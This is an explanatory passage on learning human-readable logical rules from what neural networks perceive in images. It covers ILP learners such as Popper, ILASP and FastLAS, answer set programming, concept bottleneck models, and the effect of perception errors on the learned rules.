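# Learning human-readable rules from what neural networks perceive

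## What does it mean to learn a readable rule from images?

Neuro-symbolic rule learning is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with symbolic learning. A neural network is a program with many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks recognise the contents of photographs well, but people can't tell how they reach a decision by reading the weights. A symbolic learner searches for a short logical rule that accounts for the examples. People can read the rule, but the learner needs discrete facts as input, not raw pixels. In the combined system, the network turns each image into facts, and the learner searches for a rule over those facts.

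Take a driverless taxi that has to pick a place to let its passenger out. Modak, Patton and colleagues (2024), in *SYNAPSE*, describe a system that learns this kind of choice from one person at a time. They point out that some people want to be close to a building's door while others want shade. Suppose that a passenger wants a spot on the sidewalk, near a door, with nothing in the way. As a rule:

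`good(X) :- on_sidewalk(X), near_door(X), not blocked(X).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Spot X is good if it is on the sidewalk, it is near a door, and nothing blocks it.

### From pixels to a decision

Two functions produce the decision. The perception function f maps an image to symbols. Given a street photograph with a candidate spot a, it might return on_sidewalk(a) and near_door(a). The reasoning function h maps those symbols to a label, here "good" or "not good". For an image x, the whole system computes h(f(x)). *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) splits the task the same way but uses g for perception. Some other papers use f for reasoning.

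Since h receives only the symbols, a rule cannot mention anything that f has no symbol for. If the passenger's real reason is an awning that keeps off the rain, but the vocabulary has no predicate for awnings, the learner will either fail or find another rule that happens to fit.

Each symbol also has to connect to something in the picture, a connection usually called grounding. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025), the word "orange" grounds to the set of orange objects in a scene, and "left" grounds to all pairs of objects (A, B) where A is left of B.

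In practice f is a neural network, called the perception network, whose raw outputs are probabilities. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example from driving. From a dashcam image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the rule is to stop if either is present. One option is to round the probabilities, so the red light counts as present, the pedestrian as absent, and the answer is "stop". The alternative is to carry the probabilities through the rule. If the two detections are independent, the probability that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

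In many systems, engineers write h by hand. In *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, Rader and Russo (2025) sort systems by whether the network is already trained and whether the rules are already written. Learning both at once combines the difficulties of learning either. Much of the research uses simpler tasks than taxi stops. In MNIST Addition, a standard test task, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum, so f has to recognise the digits and h has to add them. Rader and Russo count the simplicity of such tasks among the field's main limits.

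### The vocabulary of rules, and the learning task

A predicate is the symbol that stands for a concept in a rule. It can describe one thing, as in `near_door(X)`, or relate several, as in `near(X, Y)`. A lower-case argument such as `a` refers to a particular thing, while a capital letter is a variable that can stand for anything. A predicate together with its arguments is an atom. The part of a rule to the left of `:-` is its head, and the part to the right is its body. The head holds whenever everything in the body holds. A fact is a rule with an empty body.

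Background knowledge is what the learner receives besides the labels. It contains the facts from the images, and it can contain general rules too, for example:

`near_door(X) :- near(X, Y), door(Y).`

A spot counts as near a door if some object Y is close to it and is a door. An ordinary data table, with one row per spot and a fixed set of columns, has no natural way to express "some object Y". Logic programs can express it easily, which is one reason to use them for scenes where the number of objects varies.

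The labels come as examples. A positive example is an atom that the rules should yield, and a negative example is one that they should not. Here are four spots that a passenger has judged:

| Spot | on_sidewalk | near_door | blocked | Passenger's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | good |
| b | yes | yes | yes | not good |
| c | yes | no | no | not good |
| d | no | yes | no | not good |

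Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for a set of rules that fits examples like these. Its inputs are background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which a set of rules H solves the task if B and H together entail every atom in E⁺ and none in E⁻. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) states the goal more loosely, as covering as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. The looser goal is the practical one when some labels or facts are wrong.

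Each negative example in the table eliminates one shorter rule. "On the sidewalk and near a door" wrongly accepts b, "on the sidewalk and not blocked" wrongly accepts c, and "near a door and not blocked" wrongly accepts d. Only the rule with all three conditions accepts a and rejects the rest. The bare fact good(a) also satisfies the definition, but it only restates the label and predicts nothing about a new spot. Learners exclude such answers with a language bias, which restricts the predicates, conditions and variables that a rule may contain.

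Under the closed-world assumption, which ILP usually makes, anything that the program does not state or derive is false. This saves writing when the data is made by hand, but with images it means that a rule treats any object the network failed to detect as absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces such a rule from NeSyViT, a system that extracts rules from image classifiers. The rule classes an image as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. On its own, it would also class a photograph of a beach as a bathroom. It makes sense only as part of a list that the system evaluates from top to bottom, and only for images from a known set of classes.

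### What answer set programming adds

Rules without `not` can only add conclusions as facts come in. Answer set programming (ASP) is a logic language in which a new fact can also withdraw one. The condition `not blocked(X)` holds when the program cannot derive blocked(X), so the drop-off rule is a default with an exception: a sidewalk spot near a door is good until a fact such as blocked(a) turns up. ASP has a stronger negation as well, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes as `-p`. A rule with `-blocked(X)` would need positive evidence that the spot is clear, a safer demand when the detector is poor. Two further constructs, choices and constraints, appear in these lines:

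`1 { stop_at(X) : good(X) } 1.`
`:- stop_at(X), bus_lane(X).`

The choice rule makes the taxi stop at exactly one good spot. If two spots are good, the program has two solutions, or answer sets, one for each. The second line has no head. It is a constraint, and it eliminates every answer set in which the taxi stops in a bus lane. (Weak constraints attach a penalty instead, so that solutions can be ranked.)

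To check whether a set of atoms S is an answer set, we replace the variables in the program with every possible constant. We then remove each rule that contains `not p` for some p in S, and delete the `not` conditions that remain. S is an answer set if it satisfies the rules that are left and no smaller subset of S does. This definition excludes conclusions that nothing supports. The language's extra power can make it slow to compute all the answer sets. Rader and Russo note that many published tasks, such as addition, never use that power and would run faster in a simpler language.

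### The same decision as a heat map and as a weighted sum

Researchers also use the word "interpretable" for models that contain no rules. The most familiar case is the heat map, or saliency map, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) defines as a map that colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to the prediction. For spot a, the map might show warm patches over the doorway and the pavement. A viewer would know where the evidence lay, but would still have to guess whether the network responded to the door, the lamp above it or the people waiting in front. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". The map also doesn't show the logic, because "sidewalk and door" and "sidewalk or door" could colour the same pixels.

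Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested the point about logic on data where they knew the right answer. They trained small networks on AND, OR and XOR problems with added inputs that were irrelevant to the label, and checked whether 14 saliency methods scored the necessary inputs above the irrelevant ones. Every method missed necessary information in some scenario. The data were short symbolic sequences, not photographs, but if a method misses an AND between two inputs, there is little reason to trust it on a street scene. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), many methods also produce similar heat maps even after the network's weights are randomised, which casts further doubt on the maps.

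A concept bottleneck model is much closer to a rule. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network on images that carry both a label and a list of named concepts. The network first predicts the concepts, and a second component predicts the label from those predictions alone. Usually this second component is linear: it multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, the drop-off decision could look like this:

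score = 2 × on_sidewalk + 2 × near_door − 3 × blocked − 3, and the spot is good if the score is above 0.

When the concepts are 0 or 1, the formula always agrees with the logical rule. Spot a scores 1, spot b scores −2, and spots c and d score −1. The two can disagree when the concepts are probabilities. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for the sidewalk, 0.7 for the door and 0.1 for an obstruction. Rounding these values and then applying the rule accepts the spot, but the weighted sum is −0.1, so the formula rejects it.

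A weighted sum also cannot express some simple policies. For example, a passenger might accept either a sidewalk spot near a door or a shaded spot with a bench, but reject a spot that offers only sidewalk and shade, or only a door and a bench. To accept the first two spots, the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold, but to reject the other two, they must add up to no more than that. No weights satisfy both conditions, whereas two rules can state the policy directly.

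Size also affects readability. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 112 concepts to distinguish 200 species, so its full linear layer has 22,400 weights. Their model for grading knee x-rays replaces the linear layer with a small neural network. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On birds, the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network, and on x-rays it did slightly better than the standard one. As with rule-based systems, a user can correct a concept by hand and see how the prediction changes, which a heat map does not allow.

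### Facts and preferences

Modak and colleagues separate factual concepts from preferential ones. People agree on factual concepts such as "red" and "to the left of", so an outsider can check the labels and many people can contribute examples. For a preferential concept such as "a good drop-off spot", the correct answer depends on the person choosing, who supplies only a few examples. They argue that the common approach of training a neural network to predict human approval suits preferences shared by a large population but needs too much data to learn an individual's.

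In the ILP task, a second passenger who wants shade can use the same photographs, perception network and background knowledge as the first. Only the positive and negative examples change, and the learner has to find a new rule.

This division is not entirely clean. The predicate near_door looks like a fact, but it depends on what distance counts as near, and ten metres may be near for one passenger and far for another with heavy luggage. A preference can therefore affect what a predicate means as well as which conditions are chosen.

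### Why people want rules

Researchers hope that rules will make it possible to learn from little data, and that people will be able to edit and check the result. Each of these aims needs its own test.

Cropper and Dumančić write that ILP can learn from small numbers of examples, often from a single one. Four spots were enough for the drop-off rule above, but only because someone had already chosen three relevant predicates. The rule also looks easy to edit. For a passenger who uses a wheelchair, someone could add step_free(X) to the body without changing the network, provided that the network can already detect steps. A program can also prove that the rule never accepts a spot for which blocked holds. The proof is about the predicate, so it holds for the actual street only if the network applies blocked to the right spots. Marconato and colleagues warn that both interpretability and the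 reuse of concepts depend on this.

All of these aims assume that people understand the rules. Cropper and Dumančić think that they can, because logic resembles natural language. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reject that kind of argument because even short texts in a reader's own language can be confusing. They searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. Their keyword search probably missed some studies, but even if there were ten times as many, the share would be only 7%.

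Where researchers have run such tests, the gains are modest. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Participants were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the model's prediction, and 83% when they also saw the concepts, but the difference between the last two was not significant. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong: participants who saw them were right on 68% of those emails, against 55% for those who saw only the prediction. Across this study and a second one on birds, the benefits appeared only when people found the task hard, could identify the concepts easily and changed them. Participants saw lists of concepts, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether people can use a logical rule.

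## How does a program search for a rule that fits the examples?

A person can find the drop-off rule by hand when there are only three predicates and four labelled spots. The search is much larger if the perception network detects ten yes-or-no concepts, even if it gets all of them right. A rule body can require each predicate, require its negation or leave it out, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible bodies. A passenger with two separate reasons for liking a spot needs two rules, and there are about 1.74 billion pairs of bodies. A program that tested a million candidates per second would finish the pairs in about half an hour, but it would need more than a year to test every set of three rules.

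A set of rules is called a hypothesis, and the hypothesis space contains every set the learner may consider. The space grows faster still when rules relate several objects. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) derives a formula for its size. With b body predicates of at most a arguments each and v variables per rule, there are at most b × v^a possible conditions. A rule's body is a set of these conditions, so the number of bodies with up to m conditions is the number of ways to choose between 1 and m of them. For ten two-place predicates and up to three conditions, this gives 10,700 bodies with two variables, 121,575 with three and 682,800 with four.

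### Cutting the space down in advance

A language bias restricts the possible rules before the search begins. In the ten-predicate example, allowing at most three conditions per rule cuts the number of possible bodies from 59,049 to 1,161 and the number of pairs to 673,380. Forbidding negation as well leaves 176 bodies and 15,400 pairs.

Many learners take these restrictions as mode declarations, which list what may appear in the head and body of a rule. For the drop-off task, the declarations for a learner called FastLAS could be:

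`#modeh(good(var(spot))).`
`#modeb(on_sidewalk(var(spot))).`
`#modeb(near_door(var(spot))).`
`#modeb(not blocked(var(spot))).`
`#maxv(1).`

The first line permits good(X) as a head, the next three each permit one body condition, and the last limits each rule to one variable. Only eight bodies satisfy these declarations, so the person who wrote them had already excluded most possible rules before the program began its search.

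A loose bias slows the search even when the answer is short. In *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, D'Asaro (2026) ran one small task several times, changing only the number of variables allowed. FastLAS found the same one-condition rule in 0.06 seconds with two variables and in 1.7 seconds with four. With five, D'Asaro stopped the run after two minutes. A bias can also be too tight. With `#maxv(1)`, the learner could not express the condition "near some object Y that is a door", because it needs a second variable.

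Some learners use a stronger bias, in which the user supplies templates called metarules. The template P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B) fixes the shape of a rule, so the learner only has to choose the predicates. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) compares three symbolic learners inside its system for learning rules from images. Metagol, which uses templates, usually finished within 10 seconds, while ILASP, which uses mode declarations, did not finish within the five-minute limit per problem. But as Cropper and Morel point out, the user has to know which templates the answer will need.

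A program can also find some restrictions by itself. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) describes a task with eight predicates, up to four variables per rule and up to four conditions in a rule's body. This allows at least 3,183,545 rules, and any subset of them is a hypothesis. The paper's program searches the background knowledge for combinations of conditions that can never help. If no number is both odd and even, a rule that requires both will never apply. If every odd number is an integer, a rule that requires a number to be both odd and an integer has a redundant condition. In the best cases, ten seconds of this preprocessing reduced the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. The preprocessing does not remove any hypothesis that could have been the best for the training examples.

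### Learning from failures

When a hypothesis fails, many related hypotheses must fail for the same reason. Cropper and Morel built a system called Popper around this fact, and named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher of falsification. It repeats three steps:

1. Generate the smallest hypothesis that the search has not yet ruled out.
2. Test it on the examples.
3. If it accepts a negative example, rule out everything more general. If it misses a positive example, rule out everything more specific.

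Removing a condition makes a rule more general, and adding a rule makes a hypothesis more general. The opposite changes make them more specific. Popper compares hypotheses by their form. One rule is at least as general as another if its variables can be replaced so that all its literals (the head and each condition) also occur in the other rule. This test can miss logical relationships, but it always finishes.

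The 2020 version of Popper learns rules without `not`, so for the drop-off example let clear(X) replace not blocked(X). Add a fourth predicate, shaded(X), and suppose that only spot c is in the shade. As before, a is good and the other three spots are not. Four predicates make 15 rules with at least one condition, and therefore 120 hypotheses of one or two rules. The first three rounds could go like this:

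| Candidate body | Spots accepted | What Popper rules out | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| shaded(X) | c | every hypothesis with a rule that requires shade | 28 |
| on_sidewalk(X) | a, b, c | every hypothesis that contains this exact rule | 21 |
| near_door(X) | a, b, d | every hypothesis that contains this exact rule | 15 |

The first candidate misses spot a. Extra conditions can only make a rule accept fewer spots, so any rule that requires shade will miss a too. Since a is the only positive example, such a rule contributes nothing, and the smallest solution cannot contain it. The second candidate accepts b and c, which the passenger rejected. Adding another rule alongside it would not change that, so Popper discards every combination that includes it. Popper keeps the longer rule "on the sidewalk and near a door", because the extra condition might exclude b and c.

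The candidate clear(X) and the three rules with two conditions then fail because they are too general. After seven tests, only the rule with all three conditions remains, and it passes. Popper has tested eight of the 120 hypotheses.

This reasoning is safe because, without `not`, adding a rule can only add conclusions. If a learned rule could depend on the absence of something that another learned rule derives, adding a rule might remove an earlier conclusion, and the pruning could discard a correct answer.

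Popper's generator is an answer set program. Its choice rules select the head and body literals, and each answer set represents one hypothesis. When a hypothesis fails, Popper adds constraints that eliminate further answer sets. It tests small hypotheses first so that the first one to pass is also the shortest. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes that small hypotheses also eliminate more alternatives when they fail.

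To measure the value of pruning, Cropper and Morel tested Popper on a simple game with either 20 or 200 buttons. It had one minute to learn which buttons a player must press to win. Popper learned rules with ten conditions in both versions. Without pruning, it reached three conditions with 20 buttons and only one with 200.

The original version of Popper could not tolerate wrong labels. If the passenger gives different labels to two spots that have identical symbols, every hypothesis fails. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes a later version, which saves any candidate that accepts some positive examples and no negative ones, then looks for the best combination of these partial answers. *HyDI* (2026) uses Popper on noisy data, where Popper now minimises a "description length" that balances the size of the rules against their mistakes.

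### Trading length against mistakes

Two learners from Imperial College London, ILASP and FastLAS, treat learning as a search for the lowest score. Cunnington and colleagues write the score of a hypothesis H as:

score(H) = |H| + the sum of the penalties of the examples that H does not cover

Here |H| is the number of literals in H, so the drop-off rule has length four. A hypothesis covers a positive example by accepting it and a negative example by rejecting it. Each example can have its own penalty. An example without a penalty is hard, meaning the hypothesis must cover it.

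Suppose a passenger has labelled a larger set of spots, and the rule "on the sidewalk and near a door" is right about all of them except a shaded bench, far from any door, that the passenger accepted. A second rule could cover the bench, but it would need three conditions (shaded, has a bench, not blocked) to avoid accepting other benches that the passenger rejected. The choice is between one rule with 3 literals that misses one example and two rules with 7 literals in total that miss none.

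With a penalty of 10, the short hypothesis scores 3 + 10 = 13 and the long one scores 7, so the learner returns both rules. With a penalty of 2, the short hypothesis scores 3 + 2 = 5 and wins. The two tie at a penalty of 4. Repeated evidence also counts: if the passenger had accepted three such benches, each with a penalty of 2, the short hypothesis would score 9 and lose. The formula has no way to distinguish a slip of the finger from a real second preference, so the person who sets the penalty decides how much evidence an exception needs. (Some neuro-symbolic systems set it from the perception network's confidence.)

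Penalties can greatly change the rules a program learns. D'Asaro repeated an experiment in which FastLAS learns an access policy from records of granted and denied requests. One training set had 409 grants and 40 denials. When FastLAS had to fit every example, it returned about 55 rules, some of which only memorised a single user. D'Asaro then gave each example a penalty of 1. Ignoring an odd request now added one point to the total that FastLAS minimises, while a rule to memorise it added at least two, and the policy shrank to about nine rules. On requests held back from training, the shorter policy accepted 100% of legitimate requests, up from 90.5%, and about 95% of its acceptances were correct, as before.

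ILASP finds the lowest score by first listing every rule that the mode declarations allow, and then using an answer set solver to choose among them. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, explain how successive versions reduced the work in the second step. One of them, ILASP2i, gives the solver only the examples that have caught out an earlier hypothesis. On the four drop-off spots, treated as hard examples, it would proceed as follows:

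1. The empty hypothesis misses a. The shortest hypothesis that is right about a accepts every spot.
2. This wrongly accepts b. The shortest hypothesis that is right about a and b is "not blocked".
3. This wrongly accepts c. Adding c gives "near a door and not blocked".
4. This wrongly accepts d. With all four examples, only the full rule remains.

A collection of 400 photographs would repeat these four patterns many times, and the solver would need only one example of each. On tasks with hundreds of examples, ILASP2i could be more than 100 times faster than the previous version. The speedup shrinks when labels may be wrong, because ignoring a single example that doesn't fit then adds only a small penalty, and many similar examples have to accumulate before the hypothesis changes. The next version, ILASP3, determines what a hypothesis must contain to cover one example, then checks which other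 examples need the same thing.

The versions that Law and colleagues compare all start by listing every possible rule, so none of them scales to a large set. FastLAS instead builds candidate rules from the individual examples, generalises them without covering cases they should exclude, and keeps a reduced set that still contains a best answer (*NeuralFastLAS*, 2023). For spot a, it would start from the three permitted conditions that hold there and try to drop some of them. It could drop none, because each shorter rule accepts a spot that the passenger rejected. It would never build a rule that requires shade.

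FastLAS also lets the user define the penalty for each rule. In one of D'Asaro's examples, a policy based on a person's role and one based on security clearance fit the same records equally well. Adding a penalty for mentioning roles made FastLAS return the clearance policy. Such penalties could also make a learner avoid predicates that a camera detects poorly or that a passenger would find hard to understand.

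### What "optimal" means

All three learners come with a guarantee of optimality, meaning that no hypothesis in the given space scores better on the given examples than the one returned. Cropper and Morel prove this for Popper on the condition that every candidate program is certain to terminate. The guarantee does not extend to new examples.

If the drop-off task also had the predicate near_lamp(X), and a were the only one of the four spots near a street lamp, the rule "good if near a lamp" would fit all the labels with two literals. The passenger's real rule needs four, so a learner that always finds the shortest fitting rule would return the lamp rule instead. With a fifth photograph, of a blocked spot near a lamp, the lamp rule would no longer fit.

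Such accidents are likely when the vocabulary is large and the examples are few. Suppose there are 20 irrelevant predicates, each equally likely to be true or false of any given spot. The probability that at least one of them, or its negation, matches all four labels is about 93%. With ten labelled spots, it falls to about 4%. A richer vocabulary makes it more likely that the right rule is in the space, but it also requires more examples.

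The same problem occurs in standard tests. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) examined a program-analysis task with no negative examples. Popper returned rules that fitted the data because of coincidental patterns in the background knowledge and that would fail on larger programs.

A search space that excludes the right rule causes a different failure. If the rule must fit every example, the learner may report that no solution exists, which at least alerts the user. If uncovered examples only incur penalties, the learner can always leave the difficult ones uncovered and still return a rule, so the uncovered examples are worth inspecting along with the rule.

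Several hypotheses can also tie for the best score. D'Asaro used FastLAS to learn when two people are meeting, from descriptions of surveillance video that already listed each person's activity and the distances between people. Every run produced 13 rules, but FastLAS chose different ones among equally good rules, and the distance thresholds also varied. Under the rules from one run, a meeting began when both people were active and within a distance of 25, but the exact number is not very important because it changed between runs.

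The choice of score also matters. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) reports that replacing an established description-length score with a different measure of message length improved accuracy on new data and reduced the number of examples needed. Both measures favor short rules with few mistakes, but they weigh length against mistakes differently.

### What each learner can express, and how far it scales

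| | Popper | ILASP | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns rules with `not` | not in the 2020 version | yes | yes |
| Learns recursive rules | yes | yes | no |
| Learns choice rules and weak constraints | no | yes | no |
| Minimises | number of literals, or description length for noisy data | length plus penalties | a cost set by the user, plus penalties |
| Main source of delay | candidates that pruning leaves | the full list of possible rules | number of variables per rule |

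A recursive rule uses its own head predicate in its body. For example, place B is reachable from place A if a road joins them, or if a road leads from A to a third place from which B is reachable. FastLAS cannot learn such a definition, but the user can write it into the background knowledge, and FastLAS can then use reachability as an ordinary condition. FastLAS can learn the drop-off rule because the rule needs no recursion and the passenger labels good(X) directly.

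Of the three systems, ILASP can learn the widest range of rules. Law and colleagues show that it can learn the definition of a Hamiltonian graph, a graph in which a route can visit every node exactly once and return to the start. The five learned rules include a choice rule, a recursive definition and two constraints. ILASP can also learn weak constraints from pairs of options that a person has ranked, which the other two systems cannot do.

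In exchange for this range, ILASP is slower on long rules. In the button game, it learned rules with up to four conditions when there were 20 buttons and one condition when there were 200, while Popper reached ten in both cases. When Cropper and Morel asked Mark Law, ILASP's developer, how best to set up the task, he suggested learning the negation of the winning rule. This would have suited ILASP much better, but they did not use it because some of the other systems cannot handle negation. They warn readers not to conclude from such tests that one system is better than another. Aleph, an older learner that does not guarantee optimal solutions, beat Popper on the 20-button game when the rule had more than eight conditions.

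In recent tests, Popper solved all 30 of the standard tasks that Benterki and colleagues selected, in 82 seconds on average, though one took almost 20 minutes. They also replaced Popper's generator with a language model, so the search was no longer guaranteed to be complete. FastLAS learned each access policy with hard examples in about 20 seconds on a laptop. According to D'Asaro, the video task involves tens of thousands of examples. In all of these tests, the learner started with ready-made symbols.

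## What happens to the rule when the perception network makes mistakes?

The simplest way to learn rules from images is a pipeline. Engineers train the perception network on images that people have labelled with concepts. They then leave the network unchanged while a symbolic learner searches for a rule over the symbols the network outputs. The learner has no access to the images, so it cannot detect when a symbol is wrong.

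Even a good network gets something wrong in many images. Suppose a rule needs ten symbols per image, and the network gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are right in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of images. Small differences in accuracy between networks also grow with the number of symbols. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) used two networks that read 99.27% and 98.61% of handwritten digits correctly. The first would read all the digits in a 30-digit Sudoku grid correctly about 80% of the time, and the second about 66%. In practice, errors often occur together, since one blurred photograph can spoil several symbols. When they do, more images are free of errors than this calculation suggests.

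A mistake in a training image can lead the learner to the wrong rule, and a mistake in a new image can make the right rule give the wrong answer. The four drop-off spots show how the first happens. Suppose the network misses the obstruction at spot b. Spots a and b now have the same symbols but opposite labels, so no rule fits both. If the rule has to fit every example, the learner finds no solution. If every example carries the same penalty, the empty hypothesis, which accepts no spot, scores best. If the penalty for getting b wrong is at least four points lower than the penalty for getting a wrong, the learner returns "on the sidewalk and near a door". This rule omits obstructions because b was the only blocked spot and its symbols no longer show that it was blocked. With this rule, the taxi would stop at blocked spots even after someone repaired the detector.

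### Giving doubtful images less weight

FFNSL (short for Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner) uses the network's confidence to set the penalties in the learner's score. For each image in an example, it keeps the most likely reading and discards the alternatives. It then takes the lowest confidence among the readings it kept:

penalty = ⌊100 × lowest confidence⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down". One test task is Follow Suit, a card game in which four players each play a card and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. If the network reads the four cards with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty for getting that trick wrong is 81. In the drop-off example, confidences of 0.95 for spot a and 0.55 for spot b would give penalties of 96 and 56. The learner would then return a rule instead of the empty hypothesis, but the rule would lack the obstruction condition.

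The method depends on the network being less confident when it is wrong, but ordinary classifiers are often confident even in their mistakes. Cunnington and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on photographs of a standard deck of cards, then tested it on a Captain America deck. It identified only 7% of the cards correctly, yet 96% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95. They also trained EDL-GEN, a network designed to be less confident on unfamiliar images. It also misidentified most of these cards, but only 10% of its predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95.

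ILASP learned the card game from 104 tricks as a growing share of the card images was replaced with images from other decks. This kind of change between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift. Each learned rule was scored on the true cards, so the score measured only the rule. Until about 90% of the tricks had unfamiliar cards, the rules were far more accurate than a random forest (a collection of decision trees) or a neural network that learned from the same symbols. Those two needed 100 times as many tricks to come close. One reason the rules stayed accurate is that a trick with misread cards can still point to the right winner by chance, so fewer tricks were misleading than were altered. Scattered errors are also unlikely to fit the same short wrong rule.

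When every trick had unfamiliar cards, one run produced a rule that amounts to this:

`winner(X) :- player(X), not outranked(X).`

The learner created the second predicate itself, a step called predicate invention, and labelled it p1, though "outranked" is a clearer name. The predicate holds for a player if someone else played a higher card, so the rule means that the highest card wins. The condition about suits is gone. The rule is short, readable and plausible for a card game, and someone who did not know Follow Suit would have no reason to doubt it.

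The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. In the hardest deck, each card lay on a background of other cards. With 95% of the tricks altered, the ordinary network read nearly 60% of the cards as kings, so the true winner appeared to have a higher card than the other players in only 9% of the examples, compared with 19% for EDL-GEN. When every example carried the same penalty, ILASP learned the correct condition about rank in 24% of 50 runs with the ordinary network and in 72% with EDL-GEN, even though EDL-GEN produced a larger share of wrong examples.

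The evidence for the confidence penalties is mixed. For most decks, rules learned with them were no more accurate than rules learned with a constant penalty of 10. They helped on the hardest deck, but only with EDL-GEN. They also helped in a second task, in which FastLAS learned what makes a Sudoku grid invalid from 320 grids of handwritten digits. The shift in this task was a 90-degree rotation of the digits. Even the ordinary network's confidence varied on rotated digits, so the penalties carried some information.

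With unaltered digits, FastLAS learned that a grid is invalid if the same digit occurs twice in a row, column or block. When every 4×4 training grid had rotated digits, it learned that a grid is invalid if, for example, two cells in the same column lie in different blocks, which is true of every grid. Anyone who knows Sudoku could spot this mistake by reading the learned rules, unlike the mistake in the card game, because none of their conditions mentions a digit.

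Cunnington and colleagues also altered the test images. Even with a sound rule, the complete system's accuracy on the card game then fell roughly in line with the share of altered images. On one difficult deck, the random forest and neural network were more accurate than FFNSL once more than 80% of the images were altered. They did so by mostly predicting that the first player would win, which happened in 38.6% of the tricks.

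A test on photographs of indoor scenes gave similar results. Blurring, recolouring and rotating the photographs cut the scene classifier's accuracy from 87% to 11%. FastLAS still learned the correct rules when half of the training photographs were altered, but the rules were easy because each one assigned a type of scene to a category, such as a bookstore to "store".

### Testing rules on probabilities

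FFNSL reduces each image to its most likely reading before the search begins. Hillerström and Burghouts (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, instead pass the probabilities to the rule learner. Their system, Propper, modifies Popper to calculate the probability that a candidate rule accepts an image, rather than check whether it does. Propper multiplies the probabilities of conditions joined by "and", subtracts a probability from 1 for "not", and adds the probabilities of alternative rules up to a maximum of 1.

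In one of their examples, the target pattern in satellite images is a vehicle on a bridge:

| Image | vehicle | bridge | vehicle is on bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows the pattern | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| does not show it | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

If we kept only detections above 0.5, both vehicles would disappear, and no rule that requires a vehicle could accept the first image. With all three conditions, Propper gives the first image a score of 0.33 × 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.21 and the second a score of 0. The first score is low, but it still separates the two images.

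To compare rules, Propper can use cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true labels. For N images with labels y (1 or 0) and predicted probabilities p, it is:

−(1/N) × the sum of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better. On the two images above, the rule with all three conditions scores 0.77. A rule that requires only a vehicle and a bridge gives probabilities of 0.22 and 0.13 and scores 0.82, so the longer rule is better. The formula has no separate term for length, but each extra condition multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, for positive and negative images alike. A condition therefore improves the score only if it lowers the probabilities of the negative images enough to make up for any drop in those of the positive images.

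Propper still needs yes-or-no answers to prune the search, so it tries 15 thresholds and uses the one that classifies the most training images correctly. It can also allow a set share of wrongly accepted images before it discards all more general rules. As a result, it loses Popper's guarantee that the returned rule is the best one in the space.

On the satellite images, Propper learned from between one and eight examples of each kind and outperformed a support vector machine (a standard statistical classifier), a graph neural network and several versions of Popper. On the hardest set of images, the graph network and the basic version of Popper scored zero, but only 11 test images showed the pattern, so one or two images could change the scores noticeably.

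The second, larger test used 1,728 everyday photographs. The target was a person next to a car, and each method learned from eight positive and eight negative images. The table gives the average F1 score over five runs. F1 is 1 if a method accepts every positive image and no negative one, and 0 if it accepts no positive image.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Propper, choosing rules by length and mistakes | 0.947 |
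| Propper, choosing rules by cross-entropy | 0.754 |
| Support vector machine | 0.668 |
| Popper, detections above 0.3 | 0.596 |
| Popper, detections above 0.4 | 0.320 |
| Popper, detections above 0.5 | 0.466 |

Most of the gain came from keeping the probabilities. Cross-entropy did worse here than the older criterion, and it made almost no difference on the satellite images. A threshold is also hard to choose in advance. Popper, for example, did worse with a threshold of 0.4 than with 0.3 or 0.5.

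In two of the five runs, Propper learned a rule that classified every test photograph correctly. Read literally, the rule requires a person to be *on* a car, but the system calculates is_on from the positions of the detected objects, so the predicate evidently also holds for people standing beside cars.

### Training a better network with few labels

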